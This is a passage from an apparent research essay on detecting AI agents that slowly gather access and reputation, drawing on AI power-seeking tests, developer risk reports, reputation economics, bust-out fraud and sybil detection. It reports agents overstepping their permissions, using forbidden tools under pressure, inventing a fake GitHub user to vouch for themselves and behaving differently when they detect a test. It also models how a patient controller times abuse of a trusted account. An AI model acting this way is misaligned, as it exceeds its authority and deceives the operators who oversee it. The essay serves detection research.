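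That last rule strongly affects the scores. An agent with an independent 5% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages, including the opening stage without pressure, would give in at least once in 49% of scenarios (1 − 0.95¹³), which is about the average score. Before any pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the forbidden tool in only about 2.2% of scenarios, but the small Qwen 3 8B did so in 57.8%.

Wording also affects the results. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Real permissions usually have bland names, so this result is a reason to doubt that agents will decline excess access.

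| Test | What counts | Counted per | Main rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SysAdmin* | Power-seeking acts the job did not need, as judged by a model and checked by people | Job of up to 25 turns | 1.4% upheld |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Taking a specified shortcut, including in two variants that allowed it | Attempt at one task | 5.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Using a forbidden tool at least once | Scenario with up to 13 stages of pressure | 46.9% |

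Hopman and colleagues (2026) study *scheming*, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own. *Instrumental Choices* reports that they used realistic scenarios about self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting goals. They found low rates of scheming, but short additions to the prompt encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative could change the results considerably. Their measure requires concealment and a misaligned goal, so its rates can't be meaningfully compared with the shortcut rates in *Instrumental Choices*. GLM-5.1's credit transfer, which it openly reported, counts as a shortcut but would not count as scheming. An agent that planned to take resources covertly but never reached the shortcut might count only as scheming.

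The two lower figures are the better starting point for forecasting what an agent will do in ordinary work, because they come from set-ups that resemble it more closely. The high figure is a warning about what happens when an operator keeps demanding a result that the agent has no permitted way to deliver.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Developers publish their own assessments in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. In April 2026 Anthropic considered whether Claude Mythos Preview might run an unmonitored copy of itself, either inside the company or on outside servers that the model had paid for or stolen. The company found no goals that would motivate such power-seeking, but could not rule out rare cases under unusual prompts. If the model did copy itself outside the company, Anthropic thought it would most likely be taking an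 extreme step to get around an obstacle in a task. Anthropic also judged that the model probably could not act coherently and covertly over several months, which slow accumulation for a hidden purpose would require.

These are the developer's judgements rather than measured rates. The July incidents support the part about motives, since the agents gathered accounts to get past obstacles. They are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview would not try to hide a reckless act of this sort, because its successor, Mythos 5, invented a second GitHub user to vouch for the first. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. That overall result gave little warning of what Mythos 5 would do with open internet access and some safeguards off.

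By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from very low to low in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change was not based on a new measurement of how often its models acquire resources.

### What short tests miss

Even if an agent rarely oversteps, the incidents can add up. An agent that does 20 jobs a day for 60 working days and oversteps in 1.43% of them, the share that the *SysAdmin* reviewers upheld, would cause about 17 incidents in 1,200 jobs. Many would have no lasting effect, and a real agent's rate would not stay constant. Still, power-seeking that looks "minimal" in a ten-job run could leave an operator with a fair amount to clean up after three months.

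Short tests also focus on what agents take, and neither *SysAdmin* nor *Instrumental Choices* reports how reliably agents give access back. If agents mostly take what helps them finish, as the evidence suggests, much of their excess should be left over from finished jobs. The tests also leave out reputation, since their sandboxes have no real colleagues who might come to trust the agent over time. *SchemeArena* (2026) is even less realistic because it has GPT-4o invent the output of every tool. This makes it easy to run many scenarios, but an account the agent "opens" does not exist.

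*Instrumental Choices* also searched the readable text of all 1,680 samples for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test, and found 11 clear cases. Most involved Gemini 3.1 Pro facing a blocked route, and in ten of the 11 the agent did not take the shortcut. In the follow-up, Gemini took the shortcut in 7 of 9 blocked samples, so the lower rate here hints that suspecting a test improved its behaviour. However, 11 cases are few, and the follow-up used the three worst tasks.

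The search could find awareness only if the model expressed it, and it excluded encrypted reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute checked over 2,700 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found none, but in a few cases models detected that they were being evaluated and acted differently. A low measured rate is therefore weaker evidence when the model can detect a test.

### A test lasting eight weeks

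*SysAdmin* recommends tests that span days or weeks. A test for accumulation could give an agent daily maintenance work for eight weeks at a simulated company with its own email, code host and cloud service. Files and accounts would persist from day to day. Before the test starts, two people would independently write down what each job requires and when that need ends. Publishing how often they disagree would show how much of the result depends on a disputed definition of need.

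Each evening a script would list everything the agent holds, including notes to itself, and count the items that no current job requires. Adding up the daily counts gives a total in surplus asset-days. A key that the agent last needed on day 14 and still holds on day 56 adds 42 to that total. The researchers would have to report powerful assets separately, because the total counts a read-only key and an administrator account equally. They would also need a log of changes during the day. In the follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes switched on a maintenance override, finished the job and switched it off again, and an evening inventory would have missed the override.

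A rising total would not show that the agent was stockpiling, because the total also rises if an agent never cleans up. To distinguish the two, half the runs would make leftovers useful for later jobs and half would make them useless. If the excess grew faster when it was useful, the agent would be keeping things for a reason. That reason might be ordinary prudence, so in some runs the agent would also be told in week five that another model was about to take over, after which the agent would have no legitimate use for spare access. Human contractors doing the same work would provide a baseline, since people also leave unused credentials behind.

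The positive control should also be slow. The researchers would tell some agents to gather one unneeded asset a week and keep quiet about it, without telling the graders which agents these were. The share of these agents that the graders found would directly estimate how well the method detects slow accumulation.

Cost is the main obstacle. If a model stockpiled in 5% of deployments, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 runs, or about 3,300 agent-days for one model in one condition. By comparison, reproducing all 1,680 samples of *Instrumental Choices* costs around $300. Running many copies at once would save time but not money. A simulated clock would save both but would make the test less realistic.

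Eight weeks also gives the agent much more time to notice that the company is fake. *AutoHoney* offers a way around this by placing opportunities to misbehave in real production codebases instead of artificial ones. An operator could test access in a similar way by giving a working agent a spare permission that opens nothing of value, telling it when the need for the permission ends, and checking whether it hands the permission back, forgets it or tries to use it weeks later.

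## Why it pays to build trust before abusing it

Someone who plans to misuse an account usually gains by behaving well with it first. Economists and computer scientists studied this long before AI agents existed, mostly using models of trade between strangers. Their work explains why an old account is worth more than a new one, and why good behaviour may be very weak evidence of what the account holder will do next.

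### Why newcomers are distrusted

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how cooperation changes when anyone can drop a name and take a new one for free. In their model, players are paired at random each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but not who is behind it.

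If names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by punishing only those who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, this fails, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. One stable alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues": established players cheat them part of the time, and they tolerate it. If a tenth of the players leave each round, and the population is large and mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. This makes an established name worth about 1.11 points more than a new one. Its holder has a 90% chance of still being there next round, so a player who discards the name loses 1 point on average, exactly what one act of cheating gains.

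The dues waste about 5% of the benefit that full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, so some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free. In their examples from the early internet, eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and people who traded *Magic* cards expected the newcomer to send a card first. The three months of contributions that Kubeflow asks of a reviewer have a similar effect.

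An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary issues each person a single pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that it never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom. This stops people from starting over under a new name, though they can still betray others once.

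Every round in the model has the same stakes, so a good reputation can always be worth more than the gain from cheating. On a real platform the stakes vary. A seller whose reputation is worth $500 has little reason to commit a $50 fraud but a strong reason to commit a $50,000 one. The model also assumes that players don't know when they will leave, but a real seller who knows they are about to leave has no further use for a good reputation.

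*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses when it is advantageous to build a reputation through useful services and when to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in models of this kind, trust-building typically comes first and exploitation then destroys the trust. In their own model, a spy holds back from using secret information to seem ignorant, which leads the target to act more openly.

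### Three patterns of abuse

A cheat can be honest in small dealings and then cheat in a large one. In bust-out fraud, for example, a borrower builds a good credit record in order to borrow the maximum and not repay. A cheat can also alternate between good and bad conduct, or abandon an identity that has a bad reputation and start with a new one.

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested such tactics in simulated markets against five published systems for rating sellers. Each market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random and a third used the tactic under test. Buyers discovered a fraud only after 14 days, but always reported it truthfully.

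Sellers who were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones made between 126% and 225% of an honest seller's profit under four of the five systems. Under the fifth they made only 35%, because that system ties the trust a seller gains or loses to the value of the sale. Another group was honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. These sellers earned more than honest ones under three systems, though only slightly more under one of them.

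Under most systems, the most profitable of these tactics involved no trust-building. Sellers who cheated from the first day and kept replacing their accounts earned at least 2.3 times as much as honest sellers under every system, and more than the 45-day group under four of the five. All five systems let new sellers trade on fairly good terms, so sellers had little reason to build a record first. Building trust first makes sense where newcomers face real restrictions, so a platform that becomes stricter with new accounts should expect more of its abuse to come from old ones. The exact percentages matter less because they come from single runs of a market full of cheats, with free accounts.

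Alternating between honest dealing and fraud works because many rating rules restore trust too quickly after a fraud. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, by Salehi-Abari and White, examines a con man who cheats once after every fixed number of honest dealings. In one rule tested there, ratings run from −1 to 1, and each honest dealing by a seller with a positive rating closes 5% of the gap between that rating and 1, which is full trust. Once the rating is above 0.5, a fraud doubles the gap. Twenty honest dealings shrink the gap to 36% of its former size, and a fraud then doubles it to only 72%. The con man's rating therefore climbs towards full trust while the frauds continue.

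Salehi-Abari and White propose making each fraud increase the penalty for the next one and slow the recovery afterwards. This helps only against repeat offenders, and they state that their work "does not plan to identify the con-man before the con happens".

### How long should a patient cheat wait?

Suppose that an account of age *T* years would yield *G(T)* if its controller abused it now. The controller discounts future gains at a rate *r* a year, and detection, which would leave the controller with nothing, arrives at a rate *d*. The present value of a plan to abuse the account at age *T* is then *G(T)*e^(−(r+d)T), which is greatest when

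G′(T)/G(T) = r + d

The left-hand side is the yield's percentage growth rate. The controller should wait while that rate is above *r* + *d* and act when it falls to that level.

If the yield is proportional to *T*², so that doubling the account's age quadruples what it can steal, the growth rate is 2/*T* and the best age is 2/(*r* + *d*). With *r* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.15 (about a 14% chance of detection within a year), the best age is 10 years. With *d* = 0.95 (about a 61% chance), it is 2 years. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *G* or *d* for accounts that agents run.

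In this example, faster detection helps mainly by making the controller use accounts sooner. The share of accounts that survive until their planned use falls only from 22% to 15%, but each surviving account yields a twenty-fifth as much. The controller could start again sooner, but five successful two-year accounts in a row would yield only a fifth as much as one successful ten-year account.

The basic model omits upkeep and any income from honest use. If honest use earns a net *y* each year, the condition becomes G′(T) + y = (r + d)G(T), and the controller waits longer. If the yield eventually levels off and the income is high enough, staying honest permanently becomes the best plan. Upkeep shortens the wait. In the ten-year example, the plan loses money from the outset if yearly upkeep exceeds about 3% of what the account would yield at age ten.

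In the model, detection is also equally likely at every account age. If a platform stops checking old accounts, their controllers have a reason to wait longer before abusing them. Limiting what trusted accounts can do slows the growth of *G* and shortens the wait.

### When good conduct carries no information

Good conduct is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest person would have behaved differently. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) describe a reputation game in which observers who expect an opportunist to break promises become more confident that the other player is honest with each promise kept. Suppose that honest users always keep their promises and opportunists keep half of theirs. Each kept promise then doubles the odds that a user is honest, and ten kept promises multiply the odds by 1,024.

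Suppose the opportunist keeps every promise until the betrayal. Each kept promise is then equally likely to come from an honest user or an opportunist, so no number of them changes the odds. A better statistical method can't help, because the two behave identically up to that point. An observer who still assumes that opportunists break half their promises will become almost certain that this one is honest.

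This is the central difficulty in detecting slow accumulation. If the controller copies honest conduct perfectly until the moment of use, a detector has to rely on other evidence:

- the account's origin, meaning how and when someone registered it
- its links to other accounts
- its excess
- the cost of its activity, and whether anyone honest would have a reason to pay it

The hypothetical maintenance agent described at the start would pass a check of its conduct, since its fixes are good, but its old customer key would show up as excess. If the agent also spent most of its time reviewing code that its company doesn't use, someone could reasonably ask why the company was paying for that. Reputation can be in excess too. Kerr and Cohen describe "surplus trust", which a seller builds up when honest sales earn more trust than the business needs. The seller can then cheat until the surplus is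 gone without losing any ordinary trade.

### How perfect can the copying be?

A single account that does legitimate work to build trust for later abuse can behave exactly like an honest one. For example, it can submit correct software fixes, which reveal nothing about what its operator plans to do later. There may also be no hidden intention to detect, because an operator can change an agent's instructions or sell its account after years of honest use.

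Copying honest users becomes harder when preparation requires something they don't do. Noor and Payró (2026) analyse a predator that creeps up on its prey in a noisy forest and times its steps by the natural noise. If it moved only when the noise completely covered its footsteps, it would leave the pattern of sounds unchanged, but it would have to stand still whenever the forest was quiet. Similarly, an agent that asks for new permissions only when its job gives it a good excuse can avoid suspicion, but it gives up control over how fast it accumulates them and which ones it gets.

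The controller also has to know what the platform measures. Anyone can see how honest users write, but few outsiders know the normal distribution of registration times or device settings. M's agents on MuleRun, for example, registered accounts at almost even intervals. Running many accounts adds another problem, because each one might look ordinary while the accounts resemble one another too closely.

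Conversation is probably no longer much of an obstacle to passing as human. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes accounts whose personalised replies and voice notes make it hard to know whether a person is writing. But many controllers don't try to imitate a person carefully. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) classed as scams 3,769 of the 11,457 accounts that sellers had advertised with visible profiles, about a third, using a broad definition that included accounts that merely begged for likes.

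### What accounts cost

A controller can also buy an account that someone else has aged. The cheapest part of an account is the text message that confirms a new user's phone number, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive one for a customer. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. These averages give more weight to prices with more stock behind them, according to the Index's *Methodology*.

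Finished accounts cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveys shops that sell them, including one that lists new and old X accounts side by side.

| What is for sale | Price | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for X or Instagram | $0.10 | Global average | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification for WhatsApp | $1.02 | Global average | University of Cambridge |
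| "Verified" accounts on 11 platforms | $2.10 to $40 | One shop's range | DomainTools |
| New X account | $9 | One shop's price | DomainTools |
| Old X account | $20 | Same shop; age not stated | DomainTools |
| X account | $17 | Median asking price, 2024 | Beluri and colleagues |
| Instagram account | $298 | Median asking price, 2024 | Beluri and colleagues |
| YouTube account | $759 | Median asking price, 2024 | Beluri and colleagues |

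The verification prices understate the cost of getting an account, because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large provider worked 21% of the time, while those from another worked over 90% of the time. At a 21% success rate, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average.

Asking prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay for accounts. In Beluri and colleagues' data, 345 accounts priced above $20,000 made up $38 million of the $64 million total. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) reports 25,404 listings on one marketplace, Fameswap, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Amounts could be found for only 1,590 completed transactions, which came to $1.16 million, or about $730 each. The true sales total is higher because many sales happen privately.

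The comparison between new and old X accounts is more useful because both prices come from the same shop. The old accounts cost $11 more, which would hardly deter anyone planning a serious fraud. Age doesn't always raise the price. A Chinese-language shop in the same survey listed three-month-old Gmail accounts at ¥6.6, below its advertised starting price of ¥9.9. Buyers of the larger accounts are mostly paying for an audience. One seller promised in an advert to spare the buyer the effort of "starting a new account and growing it (which can take months)".

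Buying an account lets someone abuse trust that another person built. The seller may have behaved honestly throughout, and the prospect of a sale gives them a reason to keep the record clean, so the best chance of detection is at the handover. DomainTools recommends looking for a login from a new region on an unfamiliar device, followed immediately by a change of recovery email.

### What agents change

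Agents mainly reduce the cost of upkeep. A person who keeps an account active for years has to find things to post and people to talk to, and doing this for a hundred accounts is a full-time job. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In the ten-year example, waiting was unprofitable if upkeep cost more than about 3% a year. If agents bring the cost below that level, plans that used to lose money become profitable, even if accounts are worth no more and platforms detect them just as often.

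DomainTools regards the sale of old Reddit accounts with high karma, the site's score for well-received contributions, as near-certain evidence of theft, because earning karma takes years of participation that is hard to manufacture at scale. Agents weaken this rule of thumb because they can participate every day for very little money, so it is increasingly possible that the seller built the account from scratch.

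Nobody can create an account today that a platform's own records date to 2020, and accounts that old are fairly scarce. Over 70% of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues could date were less than about three and a half years old. But a controller can age a thousand accounts in the same year as one, and once agents do the work, each account takes little effort. Any large stock of accounts that people started growing with agents in 2026 will be five years old in 2031. Age therefore still shows that someone started early, but it is becoming weaker evidence of effort.

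An agent that accumulates for its own purposes may have less time than a human controller. If its operator is likely to replace it within about a year, *r* + *d* rises by roughly 1, and the ten-year wait in the example falls to about 20 months. The wait stays long if the agent expects a successor with the same aims to inherit the accounts.

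## How lenders detect bust-out fraud

Lenders rate how far they can trust borrowers and offer more credit to those who repay. In bust-out fraud, the borrower repays until their credit limits are high, then uses all the available credit and disappears. The borrower may be a real person using their own name or a *synthetic identity*, a nonexistent person whose details are partly or entirely invented.

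### One synthetic borrower

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of "Sam", a 30-year-old copywriter whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old. American lenders use Social Security numbers to identify people, although the government created them to track earnings. The child won't apply for credit for years, so nobody complains.

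Suppose Sam applies for a credit card. The lender asks a *credit bureau*, a company that collects borrowers' records from many lenders, and learns that Sam has no history. The lender refuses the application, but its enquiry causes the bureau to open a file on Sam, which the next lender will find. The bureau also assumes that the first person to apply with a number owns it, so the real child may later have to prove who they are.

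Sam then becomes an *authorised user* on someone else's card, meaning a person who may use the account but doesn't owe its debts. The account's whole history appears in Sam's file, including the years before Sam joined. The fraud-detection vendor ID Analytics estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities borrow a history this way. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, simulated the effect by adding a spotless 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit to real credit records from 2003. On a score that gives a person's percentile among all borrowers, people with no more than two accounts of their own rose from an average of 44.6 to 64.0. This was close to the best possible case. The authorised-user accounts that people really had raised their scores by only about half a point.

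With this help, Sam gets a card with a small limit, makes small purchases and pays them off. The lender raises the limit, and other lenders offer cards and loans. In *Synthetic Identity Fraud*, an article for the credit bureau Equifax, Cornwell (2019) writes that the bust-out typically comes five months after the identity becomes an authorised user, but often much later. In *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud and Synthetic Identity Risk*, TransUnion, another bureau, says the build-up often lasts up to two years. Finally, Sam borrows to the limit on every account and stops paying, and the lenders' collections staff find nobody to collect from.

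### Why a sleeper's record can look so good

A *sleeper* is a synthetic identity that is still behaving like a good customer. Honest borrowers sometimes miss payments because they forget, lose their jobs or fall ill. A sleeper has none of these problems, and whoever controls it pays on time to build a high credit score. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) notes that a synthetic identity with a high score may even receive a pre-approved offer from a lender's marketing department.

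It also cites a TransUnion finding that lenders write off the debts of fewer than 30% of likely synthetic identities in a typical portfolio, and infers that the other 70% are temporarily behaving like normal customers. The 70% figure is probably too high, because some "likely" synthetic identities may be real people with unusual files, and some people use invented details without criminal intent. Synthetic identities as a group don't have especially good records. Equifax reports that they tend to default within six to nine months of opening an account, and that they are up to five times more likely than average accounts to fall behind on payments. The excellent records belong to a patient minority, who matter most for slow accumulation.

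### The signals in order of appearance

The first signs are in the application. Sam's Social Security number, name and date of birth don't match, and a lender can check them against government records. In 2019 the check required the number holder's written consent and usually took several days, which was too slow for lenders that approve cards almost instantly. The government planned an electronic version for 2020. Lenders can also be suspicious of an adult whose number was issued after 2011, when the government began assigning numbers at random, but many immigrants fit that description too.

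Sam also has a suspiciously short past. A real 30-year-old usually has an old email address, utility bills and perhaps a fishing licence, according to the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). In a test described in McKinsey's *Fighting back against synthetic identity fraud*, 85% of profiles scored high on the depth and consistency of such traces, 10% fell just outside the normal range and 5% did worse. A lender could not refuse everyone in the bottom 5%, because if one profile in 100 were synthetic and all of these fell into that group, four out of five people in it would still be real. The Federal Reserve warns that judging people on the length of their credit history alone would penalise immigrants and people who have recently left prison.

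Someone who controls several identities ends up reusing addresses and phone numbers across them. In 2013, US prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that had used more than 7,000 synthetic identities to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards over ten years. The group had 1,800 mailing addresses, or roughly four identities per address. Families also share addresses, so lenders look for more unusual combinations, such as authorised users on several accounts who share neither a surname nor a city.

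Next, the credit file starts to grow. An identity that had no accounts in January may have eight by December, and may make a burst of new applications shortly before the bust-out. Lenders detect this with *velocity rules*, which count events within a set period, such as applications in the past 30 days. These signals usually appear before most of the money is taken, so a lender can still refuse a loan or postpone a higher limit. But a student or recent immigrant may also open several accounts in their first year, so growth suggests fraud only if it is unusual for someone in that position.

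Rising *utilisation*, the share of available credit a borrower has used, comes later. If Sam's balances jump from 20% to 90% of the limits, lenders have already paid out most of what they can lose and can only freeze the rest. TransUnion also describes "credit-hungry borrowers", real people who intend to repay but have taken on too much debt. Their accounts may look much like Sam's at this point, and a freeze could push someone who is only briefly short of money into default.

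The last signal is a payment that bounces. In the Federal Reserve's example, a fraudster owes $20,000 and appears to pay it off from a fake bank account. The lender makes the credit available again before the payment clears, the fraudster spends another $20,000, and the payment then fails. The lender loses $40,000. If it had waited for the payment to clear, it would have lost only $20,000, but honest customers would also have had to wait for their credit.

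Only the identity checks and shared details reliably come early enough to prevent the whole loss. But they reveal false identities, so they don't help when a real person plans a bust-out under their own name. The lender then has to rely on growth, applications and borrowing, which leave it much less time.

### What one lender cannot see

Each of Sam's lenders may see only a punctual customer asking for one more loan. An example with invented numbers shows how much it can help to see applications across lenders. A million people each hold cards from the same six lenders, and 100 of them are about to bust out. All 100 apply to every lender for a new loan in the same month. In any month, 1% of honest customers apply to a given lender, but only one in 10,000 applies to all six.

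| | One lender's own records | Records from all six lenders |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | One loan application | Six applications in a month |
| Fraudulent borrowers flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Honest borrowers flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | About 1% | About 50% |

Looking at applications across all six lenders finds the same 100 people with a hundredth of the false alarms. The example assumes that about 100 honest people apply to all six in one month, because a divorce or a lost job can lead someone to apply everywhere at once. If honest people applied to each lender independently, almost none would apply to all six. A real model would use more information than a single application, but any pattern found in one lender's accounts would have the same limitation.

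Lenders may also get the wider view late. If the applications go in one after another, the sixth lender may see the previous five enquiries, but the first lender will see none. The bureau's file on Sam's balances is only as current as the lenders' latest reports.

A bureau file covers one identity across lenders, so finding a group requires comparing many identities. Individual accounts are poor evidence. In the 2013 case, confirmed losses exceeded $200 million but averaged only about $8,000 per card, an unremarkable bad debt for a large lender. *Highlights of a Forum* (2017), which summarises a discussion among 14 experts convened by the US Government Accountability Office, recommends searching for apparently unconnected accounts that share a customer's phone number. The experts also noted that the traditional method, waiting for a victim to report the crime, may fail because there may be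 no victim to notice it.

### Do conventional models miss 85% to 95%?

PYMNTS's *The Fraud That 85 Percent Of Fraud Detection Systems Miss* reports a vendor executive's claim, repeated often in the industry press, that risk detection systems miss 85% to 95% of synthetic identities. The claim suggests that banks catch at most 15% of them by any means.

The original claim is much narrower. The Federal Reserve attributes it to ID Analytics, which found that models meant to catch *traditional* identity fraud had failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it considered *potential* synthetic identities. In traditional identity fraud, someone impersonates a real person and moves quickly before the victim notices. A model designed to recognise that behaviour can easily miss an invented person who spends a year paying bills. ID Analytics also had a commercial interest in the result because, according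 to Digital Transactions, it sold authentication tools.

The figure is also uncertain because it covers "potential" synthetic identities, and neither of the Federal Reserve's papers explains how ID Analytics decided which applicants were synthetic. If ID Analytics suspected 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 were really synthetic, and a conventional model flagged 100 of those 600 and nobody else, the model would have missed 90% of the suspects but only 83% of the actual synthetic identities. The figure could also understate the share missed, because it leaves out any synthetic applicants that ID Analytics failed to suspect.

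The finding suggests only that, in the late 2010s, tools for catching stolen identities were poor at catching invented ones. It doesn't measure how often lenders detect a sleeper account after opening it, which would be a closer comparison to an agent that has already gained people's trust.

### What the losses are

Estimates of the losses are even less consistent.

| Amount | Date | What it measures | Reported by |
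|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | 2016 | Financial industry's losses to synthetic identities, according to experts | GAO |
| $6 billion | 2016 | US lenders' losses to synthetic identities, estimated by Auriemma Group | Federal Reserve |
| $35 billion | 2023 | Losses to synthetic identities, estimated by FiVerity | Boston Fed |
| $1 billion a year | Not stated | Bust-out losses on bank cards, including those by real people | TransUnion |
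| $2.9 billion | First half of 2023 | Lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities | TransUnion |
| $3.3 billion | End of 2024 | Lenders' exposure to suspected synthetic identities | TransUnion |

FiVerity's estimate of losses in 2023 is about 12 times TransUnion's estimate of lenders' total exposure that summer, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. TransUnion counts four kinds of consumer credit and defines exposure as the credit that a synthetic identity can access, whether or not anyone has stolen it. But *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, describes TransUnion's mid-2024 figure as outstanding balances on accounts that a model flags. On either definition, the rise from $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion could reflect more synthetic identities, higher credit limits or a model that flags more people.

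Lenders often don't know how much they have lost to fraud. When Sam defaults, the account looks like that of a customer who ran out of money, and the lender may decide that an investigation would cost too much. If it records an ordinary credit loss, it has no reason to trace accounts linked to Sam. TransUnion's *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them* adds that the lender's models are then trained on the wrong outcome. The best-disguised frauds are probably the most likely to be mislabeled. The bureaus delete the missed payments after seven years, and the same synthetic identity can start again.

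Fraudsters can also damage the shared record directly. In *credit washing*, a borrower removes genuine bad debts from a credit report by falsely claiming to be a victim of identity theft. TransUnion counted more than $31 billion of written-off debt that disappeared from US credit reports through unusual removals in 2025. This figure is an upper limit for credit washing because it covers every unusual removal. In October 2026 the company launched risk scores for both credit washing and synthetic identities (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*).

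### What generative AI does to the signals

Generative AI mainly weakens the signals that depend on an identity seeming real. The Boston Fed describes fraudsters using generative AI to create records of a synthetic person's parents, which gives the identity some of the depth that lenders look for. *What Is Real?*, an article in the Federal Reserve's toolkit for lenders, describes AI tools that make ordinary-looking transactions at several institutions to mature the accounts, and that adjust their behaviour when it triggers alerts.

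Some signals are harder for a fraudster to remove. A child's Social Security number won't match an adult's date of birth, however convincing the life story is. A fraudster also has to obtain a large amount of credit before stealing a large sum, and a bureau can add up that credit across lenders even if each purchase looks natural. Signals tied to what the theft requires should therefore stay useful longer than signals tied to appearances. For an agent, the equivalent is the total power its accounts and permissions give it, which has to grow before the agent can do more harm.

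### What carries over to agents

Several of the lenders' methods would work against agents with little change. One is to give less weight to borrowed reputation. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their scoring model without authorised-user accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0, although the loss was larger for people with short histories. A code-hosting site could discount praise from accounts with little record of their own. In AISI's July test, the agent's second invented GitHub user tried to give the first this kind of support.

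Lenders can also wait for a payment to clear. An open-source project could similarly count a contribution towards reviewer status only after it has run without trouble in released software for several months. TransUnion argues that a customer's initial approval shouldn't become permanent proof of legitimacy. A project could follow this advice by rechecking an account's origin and links before each promotion, as a lender can before raising a limit.

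The comparison fails in three important ways. First, agents' accounts have no shared record. A bureau can connect Sam's accounts because every lender asks for the same number, but no common identifier connects the invented maintenance agent's GitHub account to its former customer's API key. Platforms would help by sharing warnings, but credit shows how slowly institutions adopt this practice. Although US law explicitly allows banks to exchange customer information about suspected money laundering, the Federal Reserve found that they still hesitated to share information about fraud because of concerns about privacy, reputation and competition.

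Reputation also has no numerical limit. A lender that gives Sam a $5,000 card knows roughly how much it can lose and can see how much of the limit Sam has used, but a project that gives an agent reviewer rights can't calculate either amount. The people who install the project's software would bear much of the damage, so the project has less reason than a lender to pay for detection.

The third missing element is a clear default. A missed payment has a date and an amount, so a lender can examine what thousands of defaulted accounts looked like six months earlier. Default doesn't prove fraud, but it gives investigators somewhere to start. By contrast, a harmful code change may be an honest mistake, or nobody may ever find it. Developers who lack real cases might simulate them, but *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) reports that a detection rule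 fired much less often on artificial fraud records from one widely used type of generator than on real ones. A threshold tuned on those artificial records would therefore let too much real fraud through.

Even the signals that carry over need new baselines. Almost every agent has a short history, and many work much faster than people, so a rule against fast-growing new accounts would flag a large share of honest agents. The useful baseline is the behavior of other agents doing similar jobs.

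The lenders' methods should transfer best to cloud computing accounts. A provider can set a spending limit, watch how much of it an agent uses and record an unpaid bill as a default. But it would have no equivalent of a credit bureau to report that the same agent had opened accounts with several competitors.

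## Finding groups of fake accounts from their social connections

Most online platforms have no shared identifier like the one that credit bureaus use, so one person or agent can open many accounts and pretend that they belong to different people. These fake accounts are called *sybils*. Since about 2006, researchers have tried to find them by examining their social connections. This works well against low-effort accounts made in bulk, but much less well against accounts that have formed connections with real users.

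### Why one controller can pass as many

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considers a network whose members know each other only through messages. He proves that without a trusted authority to tie each identity to one member, a single member can pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. Two identities can directly prove that they belong to different members only by doing something one member couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

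Such a test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 1,000 times that member's computing power can pass as 1,000 members. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass it under any number of names in turn. The program that registered M's accounts on MuleRun had this advantage because it registered them one after another.

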